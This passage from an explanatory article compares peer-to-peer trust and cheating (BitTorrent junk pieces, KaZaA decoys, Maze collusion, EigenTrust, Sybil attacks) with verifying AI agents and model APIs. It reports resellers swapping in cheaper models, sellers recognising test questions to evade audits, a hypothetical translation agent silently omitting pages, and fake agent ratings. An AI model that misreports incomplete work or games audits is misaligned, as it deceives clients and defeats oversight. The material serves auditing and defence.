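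An attestation doesn't guarantee service. Wicht and colleagues point out that the machine's owner can still shut down the protected program or deny it resources. A network could also time a test job, but an owner could use one fast machine to take the test for ten slow ones.

### Reports on finished work

An agent can also give a false or incomplete account of a job. Suppose a translation agent can't read four pages of the importer's 50-page contract and delivers the other 46 without mentioning the gap.

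An omission like this is hard for a client to notice because, as with a hidden piece, the client doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

Owners can tell their own agents to report every problem. But when the importer hires a stranger's agent, the stranger writes its instructions, and if he is paid for work that looks complete, he has little reason to make it report problems frankly.

Signed receipts would add little overhead to work of this kind, because a whole job needs one receipt instead of 1,600. If the importer's agent signs for a 50-page translation, the translator can prove that it delivered something. But the receipt won't show that four pages are missing unless the importer's agent has counted the pages.

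Receipts from other parties could be more useful. Suppose the translator sends the pages to an outside translation service, and the service signs a receipt for 46. The importer's agent could compare this with the claim that all 50 were translated. The check wouldn't work if the translator's owner also ran the service, just as a tracker can't rely on a receipt when the same person controls both accounts.

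## Checking what was delivered

A signed receipt records that something arrived, but not whether it was any good. BitTorrent clients can easily check this for pieces of a file by comparing each piece with its hash in the torrent file. Under Cohen's specification, each hash is 20 bytes, so the 1,600 hashes for a 400-megabyte file take only 32 kilobytes. If a piece doesn't match, the client throws it away and requests it again.

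Making false data that matches a listed hash would take far more computing power than anybody has. The check also works the same way whoever sent the piece, so the client doesn't need to know the sender's history. A peer that has the piece saves nothing by sending junk instead, because a quarter of a megabyte takes the same time to upload either way.

The hash shows only that a piece matches the torrent file. If someone publishes a torrent of a corrupt film, every piece will pass the check. Users therefore still have to trust whoever made the torrent file, though not the hundreds of strangers in the swarm.

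### Sending junk before the hash check

A peer that has nothing its neighbours want has a reason to send junk, because BitTorrent's rule rewards upload speed and junk counted towards it. Clients request a piece in smaller blocks, usually of 16 kilobytes, and could collect the blocks of one piece from several peers. The hash covers the whole piece, so a mismatch showed that somebody had sent junk but not who.

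In *Exploiting BitTorrent For Fun (But Not Profit)*, Liogkas, Nelson and colleagues built a client that claimed to have pieces it lacked and sent junk when a neighbour asked for one. It announced another 5% of the file's pieces every five seconds, because announcing them all at once would have made it look like a seed, and many clients don't let seeds request pieces. They tested it on PlanetLab with seven honest leechers, a seed with limited upload speed and a 113-megabyte file. Over 20 runs, the cheating client's median download speed was 22% higher than when it behaved honestly. The conditions favoured it, since it was the only peer without a bandwidth limit, and the advantage shrank when the seed was faster.

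The fix was to download all the blocks of a piece from the same peer and remember which peers sent bad data. Azureus already did this. It blacklisted the cheating client for the rest of the download after four junk pieces. With quarter-megabyte pieces, the victim wasted about a megabyte. A banned cheat could come back under another identity, but it would have to upload another megabyte of junk each time.

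### Corrupt songs on KaZaA

KaZaA had hashes too, but no trusted list of the right ones. Users searched by title and artist, and each result came with a hash of the whole file. The client could use the hash to find more copies of the same version, but not to check whether that version was really the song. Record companies exploited this by paying firms such as Overpeer to flood the network with decoys. A common decoy was a real song with tens of seconds of noise in the middle.

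In *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues measured how well this worked. On 1 May 2004, they used ten computers to search for seven recent hit songs on nearly all of KaZaA's 20,000 to 30,000 supernodes, the peers that kept the search indexes. Each song existed in thousands of versions, so they downloaded the most popular ones, which accounted for most of the copies. A program marked a version as corrupt if it wouldn't decode as music or if its length differed from the CD track's by more than 10%.

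| Song | Copies found | Corrupt copies, among versions tested |
|---|---|---|
| My Band | 1,816,663 | 77% |
| Naughty Girl | 631,387 | 69% |
| Tipsy | 853,688 | 61% |
| Toxic | 650,529 | 52% |
| Where Is the Love? | 448,987 | 38% |
| Hey Ya | 734,108 | 37% |
| Ocean Avenue | 174,106 | 19% |

To check the program, the researchers listened to all 651 versions it had passed for two songs. About 8% were corrupt or were a different song under a false title, so the table slightly understates the problem. Their claim that the program never rejected a good file seems too strong, because a long remix would fail the length test. But such mistakes were probably rare, because three of the five older hits that nobody had much reason to sabotage had under 2% corrupt copies.

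Users helped spread the decoys, because anyone who downloaded a corrupt song into their shared folder without listening to it began supplying it to others. A BitTorrent client checks each piece before announcing it to other peers, so honest peers don't pass on corrupt data.

### Work with no correct answer in advance

Downloaders can check a file against hashes that the publisher calculated in advance. This doesn't work for a new translation, because there is no text to hash beforehand and two good translators will produce different texts.

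Some work for agents is easier to check. If the importer's agent orders a program, it can run the program against a set of tests. If it orders the cheapest route for a shipment, it can confirm that the route exists and what it costs, but not that it is the cheapest. Much of what people want from agents, including summaries, translations and advice, has no such test.

Wang and colleagues propose that clients demand stronger evidence for riskier jobs. For public, low-risk work, a client would rely on its own past dealings or on shared ratings. For medium-risk work, it would first give the agent a small test task. For work that involved private data or couldn't be undone, it would demand signed logs of the tools the agent used and an attestation from the agent's hardware.

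A simulation of 100 agents tested part of this. Each job needed one agent to make a poster and another to publish it, and some agents advertised false skills with inflated scores. When 20% of the agents were fakes, a client that hired the top-scoring candidate completed 2% of its jobs. A second client, which gave the leading poster-makers a test task and asked the publisher for signed evidence, completed 66%. When 50% were fakes, the second client completed 40%.

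The simulation uses no AI models and reduces an agent's fit for a job to a single number. The results show how much test tasks can help if fakes fail them. An agent that does the test well and then skimps on the paid job would get through.

### Test questions and repeated work

Sellers can also cheat by recognising the tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a seller that secretly runs a cheap AI model could keep a list of well-known test questions and send only those to the expensive model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that sellers could do much the same with any test whose questions look unusual.

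A hidden test is harder to evade. Suppose the importer's agent already has a good translation of one page of an old contract. It could slip that page into the 50-page contract and compare the translator's version with its own. The extra page adds only 2% to the price, but if the translator skips four of the 51 pages at random, the chance that the test page is among them is only about 8%.

Repeating the work is the most general check. Hiring a second translator for everything would double the cost, so a client would normally repeat only a sample. If the results differ, the client has to decide whether someone cheated. Cai and colleagues ran two open AI models on their own machines and compared the answers with those from commercial services offering the same models. They set the models to always pick the most likely next word, which should make the output repeatable. Across 100 prompts, the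 answers never matched exactly, probably because the services used different hardware and software. Agreement can also mislead, because two translation agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake.

### Proving which model ran

Some AI chips also support attestation and can run a whole model inside a protected area. Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slowed a small model on one such chip, Nvidia's H100. It reduced output by 3% with 64 requests at once, from 971 to 943 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and by 15% with a single request.

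Of the strong checks, this one has the lowest overhead for a busy seller, at 3%, provided the seller has the right hardware and agrees to use it. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee. That matters when an agent hires a stranger, because the stranger may have physical access to the machine.

With a cryptographic proof, the client doesn't have to trust the hardware. The seller first publishes a fingerprint of its model, then produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced a given answer from a given prompt. The client can check the proof without having the model or repeating the work.

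These proofs have become much faster but are still slow. One system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves the processing of 4,096 tokens by a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model takes.

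The proof costs about 6.4 cents, more than the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents for an entire job. It is about 135 megabytes, and a client needs 19 seconds to check it. Sable also leaks a little information about the model with each proof, so it suits models that are already public.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which keeps the model secret. Its proofs are smaller, at about 19 megabytes, but Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, though an optional setting applies a less strict check to every token of a reply.

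Proving only a sample of the calculation takes less computing than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method in which the seller commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals some of them for the client to check. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check about 12. However, the check can miss a change outside the sample.

None of these methods shows that an answer is correct. The importer's agent could receive valid proof that the advertised model produced a translation, even if the translation is bad.

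### Audits of AI services

Most companies that sell access to AI models offer no proof of which model they ran. The customer pays for a named model and gets back text, so the seller can save money by running a cheaper one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers by sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5", for example, looked like a small open model with 9 billion parameters.

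The researchers also tried the method on six services they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 cases should be a false alarm. But some of the 11 look like mistakes. In two, the closest match was a larger version of the advertised model (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini), which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to supply.

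A reseller can also run the right model and still deliver worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers but got only about 37% of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

A seller who cheats carefully would swap in a different model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for this. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, which the seller can't easily recognise as a test, and runs the advertised model to calculate how improbable each answer would be if that model had written it. The auditor then adjusts for the seller's settings, such as how much randomness it uses, and counts the answers that still look very improbable. One audit costs less than 16 cents, not including two to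 eight minutes of computing time on a graphics chip.

The researchers tested the audit on 16 combinations of models and settings. When the seller substituted 10% of answers, the audit caught it 99% of the time in the median combination. In the hardest combination, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model. There the audit never caught a 10% substitution, and it caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. It also wrongly flagged one honest service in about 7% of audits. Because the auditor has to run the advertised model, the method works only for models that anyone can download.

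### How often to check

A client that can't afford to check every job can check some of them at random and rely on a penalty to deter cheating on the rest. If a seller gains *g* by cheating on a job, the client checks a share *q* of jobs, and getting caught costs the seller *F*, then:

```
average profit from cheating = g − q × F
honesty pays when q × F ≥ g
```

Suppose a translation agent saves $0.40 per job by secretly using a cheaper model, and its client checks 5% of jobs. *F* must then be at least $0.40/0.05, or $8, because an agent that always cheats will on average have cheated on 20 jobs, and gained $8, by the time of the first check.

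Checking more often allows a smaller penalty. If the client checked 20% of jobs, *F* could fall to $2. But if each check costs the client $1, checking would add 20 cents to the average job instead of 5 cents.

In BitTorrent, the extreme case, a client checks every piece, so *q* is 1. Losing a trading partner for the rest of the download is then a large enough penalty that a peer usually gains nothing by sending junk.

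The condition assumes that a check always catches a cheat and never condemns an honest seller. If it catches cheats with probability *d* and wrongly accuses honest sellers with probability *f*, the condition becomes:

```
q × (d − f) × F ≥ g
```

Zhang and colleagues' main method caught 95% of substitutions (*d*) and wrongly accused honest services 3% of the time (*f*). If those rates applied to single jobs, the penalty *F* would have to rise from $8 to about $8.70. With their second method, which missed 19% of substitutions and wrongly accused honest services 5% of the time, *F* would have to be about $10.40. If the seller can recognise every check and behave well only during checks, *d* is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter substitution.

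The condition also assumes the seller can't escape the penalty. If the only penalty is a ruined reputation, *F* can't be more than it would cost the seller to replace its identity, including any business it loses while starting again. If a new identity with equally good prospects costs $1, the client has to check 40% of jobs to deter the same translation agent. An established agent that makes an honest profit of 20 cents per job would lose at least $8 if it expects at least 40 more jobs under its current name, but one that plans to close next week would lose almost nothing.

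Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. A customer who caught a reseller cheating might have had no way to penalise it unless it had paid a deposit.

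## Reputation scores pooled from strangers

The risk of losing its reputation deters a seller from cheating only if future customers learn how it treated earlier ones. BitTorrent peers don't need this information because they trade with the same few neighbours for a whole download. But in a large network, most users have never dealt with each other.

Direct reciprocity, in which users serve only those who have served them, could rarely have worked on Maze, a file-sharing network that a team at Peking University built and ran. In *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues analysed the network's complete records for a month in early 2005, when more than 161,000 users made over 32 million transfers. The average user uploaded to about 28 others, fewer than one in 5,000 of the network's users. Users who uploaded to someone did so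 about seven times on average, but the recipient had ever uploaded anything to them in only about 1% of cases.

Shared ratings can fill the gap, but each peer then has to decide whose ratings to believe.

### How EigenTrust weighs a rating

A simple average of peers' ratings gives a liar's rating as much weight as an honest one. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed weighting each peer's ratings by that peer's score, because peers that supply genuine files are probably also honest about others. They wanted to help peers avoid decoy files like those on KaZaA, but a network could also use the scores to reward good suppliers with faster service.

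The calculation has three steps:

1. Peer *i* counts its satisfactory downloads from peer *j* and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. The result is *s_ij*.
2. It replaces any negative result with zero and divides each result by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1.
3. The network recalculates everyone's score again and again until the scores stop changing.

```
c_ij   = max(s_ij, 0) / (sum over all j of max(s_ij, 0))
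t(k+1) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(k) + a p
```

Here *t(k)* is the list of scores after *k* rounds, and *C* is the table of normalised ratings *c_ij*. Multiplying by *Cᵀ*, which is *C* with its rows and columns swapped, adds up the ratings each peer has received, weighted by the scores of the peers that gave them. The entries of *p* add up to 1, shared among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and are zero for everyone else. Each round, a fraction *a* of all trust goes back to the pre-trusted peers. A peer that has rated no one positively also passes its trust to them.

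Suppose A is the only pre-trusted peer, *a* is 0.1, and three peers have rated each other like this:

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By A | – | 3 | 1 |
| By B | 2 | – | 2 |
| By C | 4 | −1 | – |

After normalising, A gives 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C. B gives half to each of the others, and C gives everything to A. The calculation starts with all the trust at A:

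| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.606 | 0.068 | 0.326 |
| 3 | 0.424 | 0.409 | 0.167 |
| Final | 0.454 | 0.306 | 0.240 |

In round 2, for example, A's score is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.675 + 1 × 0.225) + 0.1, or 0.606. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Normalising stops a peer from giving a friend a million points, since a peer can only pass on the trust it has. But it also loses information, because if peer C has a bad experience with peer B, the formula treats the two as if they had never met.

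### Colluders with and without a trusted customer

Now suppose B and C send A only junk and rate only each other. A has no positive ratings to give, so its trust goes to the pre-trusted peer, which is A itself. A's score is 1 and the colluders' scores are 0, however highly they rate each other. If *p* had treated all three peers as equally trustworthy, B and C together would have ended up with 95% of the trust.

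The result is very different if B sends A one genuine file. A has no other good downloads, so it passes all its trust to B. B passes its trust to C, and C passes its trust back to B. Only a tenth of the pair's trust leaves in each round, and B ends with a score of 0.474, C with 0.426 and A with 0.1. A real pre-trusted peer would have rated many others, so B would get a much smaller share, but the colluders would still multiply whatever trust they got.

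Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added varying numbers of malicious ones. In one case, 40% of all peers were colluders that served only junk and rated one another in a ring. About 87% of downloads were junk when peers chose their suppliers at random, compared with about 10% when they used EigenTrust. Half of that 10% came from mistakes by honest peers, which were set to send a bad file 5% of the time.

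Colluders did better when they earned some trust first. In a network with 20 malicious peers and 53 honest ones, they did the most damage by sending genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads junk. They needed fewer genuine uploads when some of them served only genuine files and gave high ratings to others that served only junk. The group could then get 5,000 junk files downloaded for about 400 genuine uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when every colluder served both kinds of file.

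EigenTrust offers no protection against a peer that sends a virus once in every 100 uploads and otherwise behaves perfectly. Kamvar and colleagues thought this acceptable for networks that mostly shared music and films. The same gap would matter more for AI agents, since a translation agent that leaked one contract in 100 would keep an excellent score.

A network also has to decide how to use the scores. When peers always chose the supplier with the highest score, one peer gradually took over nearly all the uploads it could handle. Choosing at random in proportion to the scores spread the work much better. It also let the designers reserve 10% of choices for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build a record. (A Sybil attacker could fill this reserved share with new identities.)

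### Collusion in Maze

Maze's points system gave its users a reason to collude. Users with more points waited less for downloads, and they had voted to make uploading earn more points than downloading used. Uploading earned 1.5 points per megabyte. Downloading used 1 point per megabyte for the first 100 megabytes of a file, and the rate fell in stages to 0.1 beyond 800 megabytes.

If two users sent each other a 1,000-megabyte file, each earned 1,500 points and lost 490. They could keep swapping the same file and each gain about 1,000 points per exchange, without helping anyone else.

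Throwaway accounts were even more profitable. Every new account started with 4,096 points. Downloading a 3,000-megabyte file used 690 points and earned the uploader 4,500. One new account could download five such files from its owner's main account, earning that account 22,500 points. The main account was worth keeping because Maze displayed a list of its top contributors and users built up lists of friends.

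Maze's central server kept a record of every transfer, so Lian and colleagues could look for these patterns across the whole network:

| Pattern | What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated files | Total traffic from one user to another more than five times the amount of distinct data | 890 of about 4.5 million links |
| Colluding pairs | More than half of two users' combined uploads going to each other | 73 of 28,000 pairs that had uploaded to each other |
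| Throwaway accounts | Many accounts on few machines downloading from one user | Up to seven accounts per machine, compared with one or two for most uploaders' customers |
| Concentrated uploads | More than 60% of a large uploader's traffic going to one machine | Seven users who had each uploaded over 50 gigabytes |

One user uploaded the same 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times. Most of the colluding pairs had similar internet addresses, as expected if they were using a fast local connection to run up points. The suspected throwaway accounts generally downloaded from only one user and disappeared after a day or two.

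These were small numbers for such a big network. The 73 pairs contain at most 146 people, less than 0.1% of users. But the colluders had no reason to hide, because Maze did nothing to stop them, and the searches caught only the obvious cases. Changing a single bit in a file would have gotten it past the search for repeated files.

The searches could also flag innocent people. A user whom Lian and colleagues call Ted had sent repeated files to eight others, which looked like a ring of throwaway accounts. They concluded that he was probably honest because he was the month's biggest uploader, with 3.8 terabytes, and the eight had widely scattered addresses.

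### How EigenTrust would have ranked Maze's users

Lian and colleagues then ran EigenTrust on the Maze records. They made each user's rating of another proportional to the amount downloaded from that user, chose ten well-known users as pre-trusted peers and set *a* to 0.1. Scores for the roughly 9,600 users who had uploaded more than 10 gigabytes fell into two bands. The lower band held 551 users, whose scores were about a thousand times lower than those of others who had uploaded similar amounts.

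If EigenTrust had worked well, it would have put the colluders in the lower band. The researchers checked 14 users their searches had identified. One had a score of zero and some were in the lower band, but many were in the upper one.

A colluder they call Larry had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, 29 of them to his partners. Ted, a pre-trusted user, had downloaded 734 kilobytes from him, about 0.6% of Ted's downloads that month. This transfer raised Larry's score nearly tenfold and moved him from 1,905th place to 334th. B's single genuine file worked the same way in the three-peer example. Larry may not have planned the transfer, since Maze users chose whom to download from mainly by who had the file they wanted, and a trusted user could easily end up helping a colluder.

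An apparently honest user called Wayne landed in the lower band. He had served 722 accounts on 614 machines, but most of them were at his own university. People there had downloaded 5.6 terabytes from the rest of the network and uploaded only 172 gigabytes to it, so little trust flowed in from outside, and the many users he had served there had little to pass on to him.

These results look much worse than the simulations, partly because the cheats were different. The simulated colluders sent junk, so honest peers had no reason to trust them unless they also sent genuine files. Maze's colluders shared genuine files and lied about how much they contributed. Lian and colleagues also based ratings on the amount of data sent, so sending the same DVD image 29 times counted as 29 contributions.

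The researchers found that the share of a user's uploads going to a single machine was a better guide to collusion. All 14 colluders had a high share, while Wayne and another local distributor had low ones. However, this comparison favours the measure, because the researchers had used it to help find the colluders. They also couldn't reliably tell which accounts belonged to the same machine, so they didn't think the measure was ready for automatic use.

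### The entries in an agent registry

Public agent registries let researchers study AI agents in a similar way. Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and all the ratings in the ERC-8004 registries. Few of the registrations came with a valid file declaring a service.

Many of the others were little more than placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no link to a file, 446 bulk transactions had created nearly half of all entries, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. Across the three blockchains, 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, shared the same one-line description of an AI trading agent.

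Some of this has an innocent explanation. An account connected with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and then passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. The account was handing out identities to others, although it looked like one huge owner.

Ratings were also scarce on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, where about 5% of agents had received any, compared with 56% on Base. OB-David separately found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that 95% of Ethereum's agents had no clients on record by 9 June. Some may have had clients that the public ledger doesn't show, but a customer choosing from the registry can't see those.

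### Ratings without evidence

The registry held about 155,000 ratings. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators, but the registry can identify them only by their wallet addresses, so an owner can open another wallet and use it to rate their own agent.

A reviewer can attach proof of payment or a link to the task, but the registry doesn't require this or check it. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each blockchain had neither. Reviewers might have paid without bothering to say so, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments on Base of the kind that x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made one from the wallet they used for rating. (Some of the rest could have used a free service or paid from another wallet.)

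The numbers are hard to interpret. Some reviewers score agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, even under the same label, "review". Others enter 1 if an agent is online, or enter its revenue in dollars. An average of all these numbers has no clear meaning.

The average rating is also easy to distort, because the registry accepts values as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero.

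### What it takes to raise an average

A service that uses the ratings could ignore any number outside the range from 0 to 100. An owner who wants a better average would then have to add many high ratings. Xiong and colleagues give the number needed as:

```
k = ceil( n × (T − m) / (vmax − T) )
```

The agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, *T* is the target, *vmax* is the highest score allowed, and "ceil" means rounding up. With ten ratings averaging 80, a target of 90 and a highest score of 100, *k* is 10 × 10/10 = 10, so the agent needs ten ratings of 100. It then has 1,800 points over 20 ratings, an average of 90.

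At the median fee on Base, $0.0027 per rating, this comes to about three cents, compared with about four cents on BNB Smart Chain and 55 cents on Ethereum. Reaching 95 would take 30 ratings, or eight cents on Base. The owner doesn't need a new wallet for each rating, because the registry lets a reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly, as one reviewer on Base did 1,181 times.

Most agents have so few ratings that even this overstates the effort. On each blockchain, the median rated agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach 90. Among agents on Base that had received traceable payments, the median total was about 70 cents, roughly 259 times the fee for one rating.

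Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or another measure that extreme values don't affect. This would stop a single rating of −155,000 from ruining an agent's score, but it wouldn't do much against someone who adds many high ratings. If the ten original ratings were all 80, adding ten ratings of 100 would raise both the average and the median to 90.

The researchers didn't measure whether a manipulated score had ever led anyone to lose money. Buyers who ignore the ratings can't be misled by them, and the small payments suggest that little depends on the ratings yet.

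### Reviewers with the same first funder

Every new wallet needs some currency to pay fees, unless someone else pays them. Xiong and colleagues identified the wallet that first sent money to each reviewer, then the wallet that first funded that one, and so on back to the original wallet. They treated reviewers whose money came from the same original wallet as a coordinated group, even if they were on different blockchains.

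| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 74% | 59% | 91% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 247 (16%) | 3,356 (78%) | 24,822 (87%) |

Altogether, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents would have no ratings left, but this count depends on whether a shared funder means a shared owner.

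Grouping wallets by their first funder could easily mistake an exchange's customers for one owner. Many people buy their first digital currency on an exchange and then withdraw it to a new wallet, so thousands of strangers can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that hold and send money on a blockchain) from the possible funders, but exchanges usually pay withdrawals from ordinary wallets, and the paper describes no exception for these. Tracing the money back through several wallets makes the problem worse, because it also links anyone whose first funds came from one of the exchange's customers.

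A platform could also look like a single owner, and the data on Base suggest this may have happened. Reviewers there attached proof of payment to 770 ratings. For 669 of these, the proof included a reference that matched a real payment, and all but one of those payments went to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a platform that holds buyers' money until a job is finished. Yet the funding test flagged 713 of the 770 ratings, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cited a real payment.

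Some owners may have been paying their own agents, and some reviewers may have copied the references from the public ledger. But the same pattern would appear if the platform had set up its customers' wallets and sent them a little money for fees. In an earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, applications were expected to cover reviewers' fees.

The flagged ratings also don't look like simple self-promotion on every chain. Among Ethereum agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by nine, and on Base they made almost no difference. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder posted about three quarters of all ratings, and most of those ratings were 70 out of 100. They could come from an automated service that rates agents in bulk, and such ratings may be useless to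 customers without being meant to deceive them.

Other cases are much more suspicious. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet rated ten agents 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. This is the clearest example of coordination in the study, but the funding test could miss it because the test excludes smart contracts as funders. Trust Agent, a vendor of agent checks, reports that in a later sweep of 374,082 ratings on Base, three quarters were for a single agent and came from just 62 addresses.

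The flagged percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of money. The true share of fake reviewers could be much lower, since the funding test may have linked strangers who used the same exchange or platform. Regardless of that test, the scores are a poor basis for hiring an agent because almost no ratings come with evidence.

### Leaving the filtering to others

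The standard's designers never intended the registry's average to be a finished score. In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote that scoring would probably happen outside the blockchain, through specialised services. That draft also required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. The later draft kept a signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100.

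The deployed version has neither safeguard. Authorisation would have kept strangers from attacking an agent's score, but it wouldn't have stopped owners from authorising their own extra wallets. According to the later draft, authorisation was only a partial defence, and fake identities could still inflate an agent's reputation. An agent could also refuse to authorise a client it expected to complain.

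Anyone who asks the deployed registry for an average must now supply a list of reviewers to include. According to CryptoSlate, the design assumes that people will buy reviews and collude, and it leaves marketplaces, insurers and auditors to work out their own ways of deciding whom to trust. One participant in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004* defends a similar choice about deposits, arguing that they offer little security without a way to settle disputes and that one built-in system wouldn't suit every kind of agent. RNWY, which runs a site about agent reputation, reports that Davide Crapis, one of the designers, proposed independent monitoring services in February 2026.

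Helixa, one of the existing outside services, calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's average, but this helps only its customers. Xiong and colleagues found that the wider system for rating reviewers, which the designers had expected others to build, didn't exist yet. They sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments. The standard doesn't seem to have changed in response.

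The registry leaves customers to choose which reviewers to trust. This is reasonable to a point, because buyers of translations and buyers of trading advice may want to trust different reviewers, but choosing them is the hard part. The list a customer has to supply serves much the same purpose as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers.

Running EigenTrust on the registry wouldn't help much at present. On Maze, the people who gave ratings also supplied files, so they could earn trust themselves. OB-David found that most ratings on Ethereum came from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely rated one another. A wallet that only gives ratings never receives any, so EigenTrust would give it a score of zero unless someone had put it on the pre-trusted list. (*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a different calculation, in which extra identities can't increase the trust that honest agents extend to a group.)

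Xiong and colleagues also recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task. At the average x402 payment of five and a half cents, ten fake ratings would then require 55 cents in payments instead of three cents in fees. But an owner who pays their own agent gets the money back, just as two BitTorrent users can sign receipts for a transfer that never happened. The requirement would make fake ratings much more expensive only if someone else kept part of each payment. For example, a platform that took 20% would keep 11 of the 55 cents.

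The importer's agent could start with a short list of reviewers it has reason to trust, such as the agents of other importers that its owner already deals with. If three of them had paid the same translator and been satisfied, their ratings would be better evidence than hundreds from unknown wallets. But with so few ratings in the registry, often none of them would have hired the translator the agent was considering.

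## Sybil attacks and defences against them

The importer's agent can't rely on strangers' ratings, because a hundred unknown wallets may belong to one person. Running many identities to gain service or influence is called a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research asked how a peer that knows others only through network messages could tell that two identities belong to different parties.

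### Why tests and vouching fail

Suppose a network makes each new peer solve a puzzle that takes the slowest honest computer one minute, and rejects anyone who takes longer. An attacker with a computer 50 times as fast can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and enter as 50 peers. If peers can join at different times, even the slowest computer can solve one puzzle after another and add 60 identities an hour indefinitely.

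To limit how many identities an attacker can hold, the network would have to make every identity solve a puzzle at the same moment. It would also have to repeat the test regularly, because otherwise an attacker could keep its old identities while earning new ones, and so honest peers would spend much of their time solving puzzles.

Letting existing peers vouch for new ones doesn't prevent Sybil attacks. If three accepted peers are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that one party can always pose as many unless a trusted authority issues identities. He allowed an exception when all participants have similar resources and coordinate their tests closely, but no large open network meets those conditions.

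### False entries in BitTorrent's index

Many BitTorrent clients can find peers without a tracker by using a distributed hash table, an index that the clients store jointly. Each client has a long number as its position in the index. Each torrent also has a number, and the clients whose numbers are closest to it keep the list of peers in the torrent's swarm.

Since clients could choose their own numbers, an attacker could create identities next to a torrent's number. The attacker could record who asked for the file, or hide the swarm by leaving peers off the list. Wang and Kangasharju, in *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT* (2012), used decoy clients to look for such attacks and estimated that BitTorrent's main index contained about 300,000 fake identities.

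### Winning several slots from one peer

Levin and colleagues describe two ways that extra identities help a BitTorrent leecher. In the simpler one, each identity asks for other peers' random slots, so ten identities can expect roughly ten times as many slots as one. Every peer would therefore do best to create as many identities as it could, but everyone would be worse off if they all did.

An attacker can also win several ranked slots at the same peer. Take the earlier leecher that has 40 KB/s to give, three ranked slots and one random slot. Its other neighbours send it 12, 9, 8 and 0 KB/s. An attacker with 30 KB/s to spend has these options:

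| Identities | Each must send just over (KB/s) | Total sent (KB/s) | Received through ranked slots (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 30 |

Three identities would require more than the 30 KB/s the attacker can upload, but with two it receives 20 KB/s by uploading about 18. With one identity, it would receive only 10 KB/s, even if it uploaded all 30. If it knew a second leecher with the same bids, it could win one slot at each by uploading about 16 KB/s in total, so the attack is most useful when good partners are scarce. In 2008, Levin and colleagues knew of no client that used this attack.

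### Splitting an identity between neighbours

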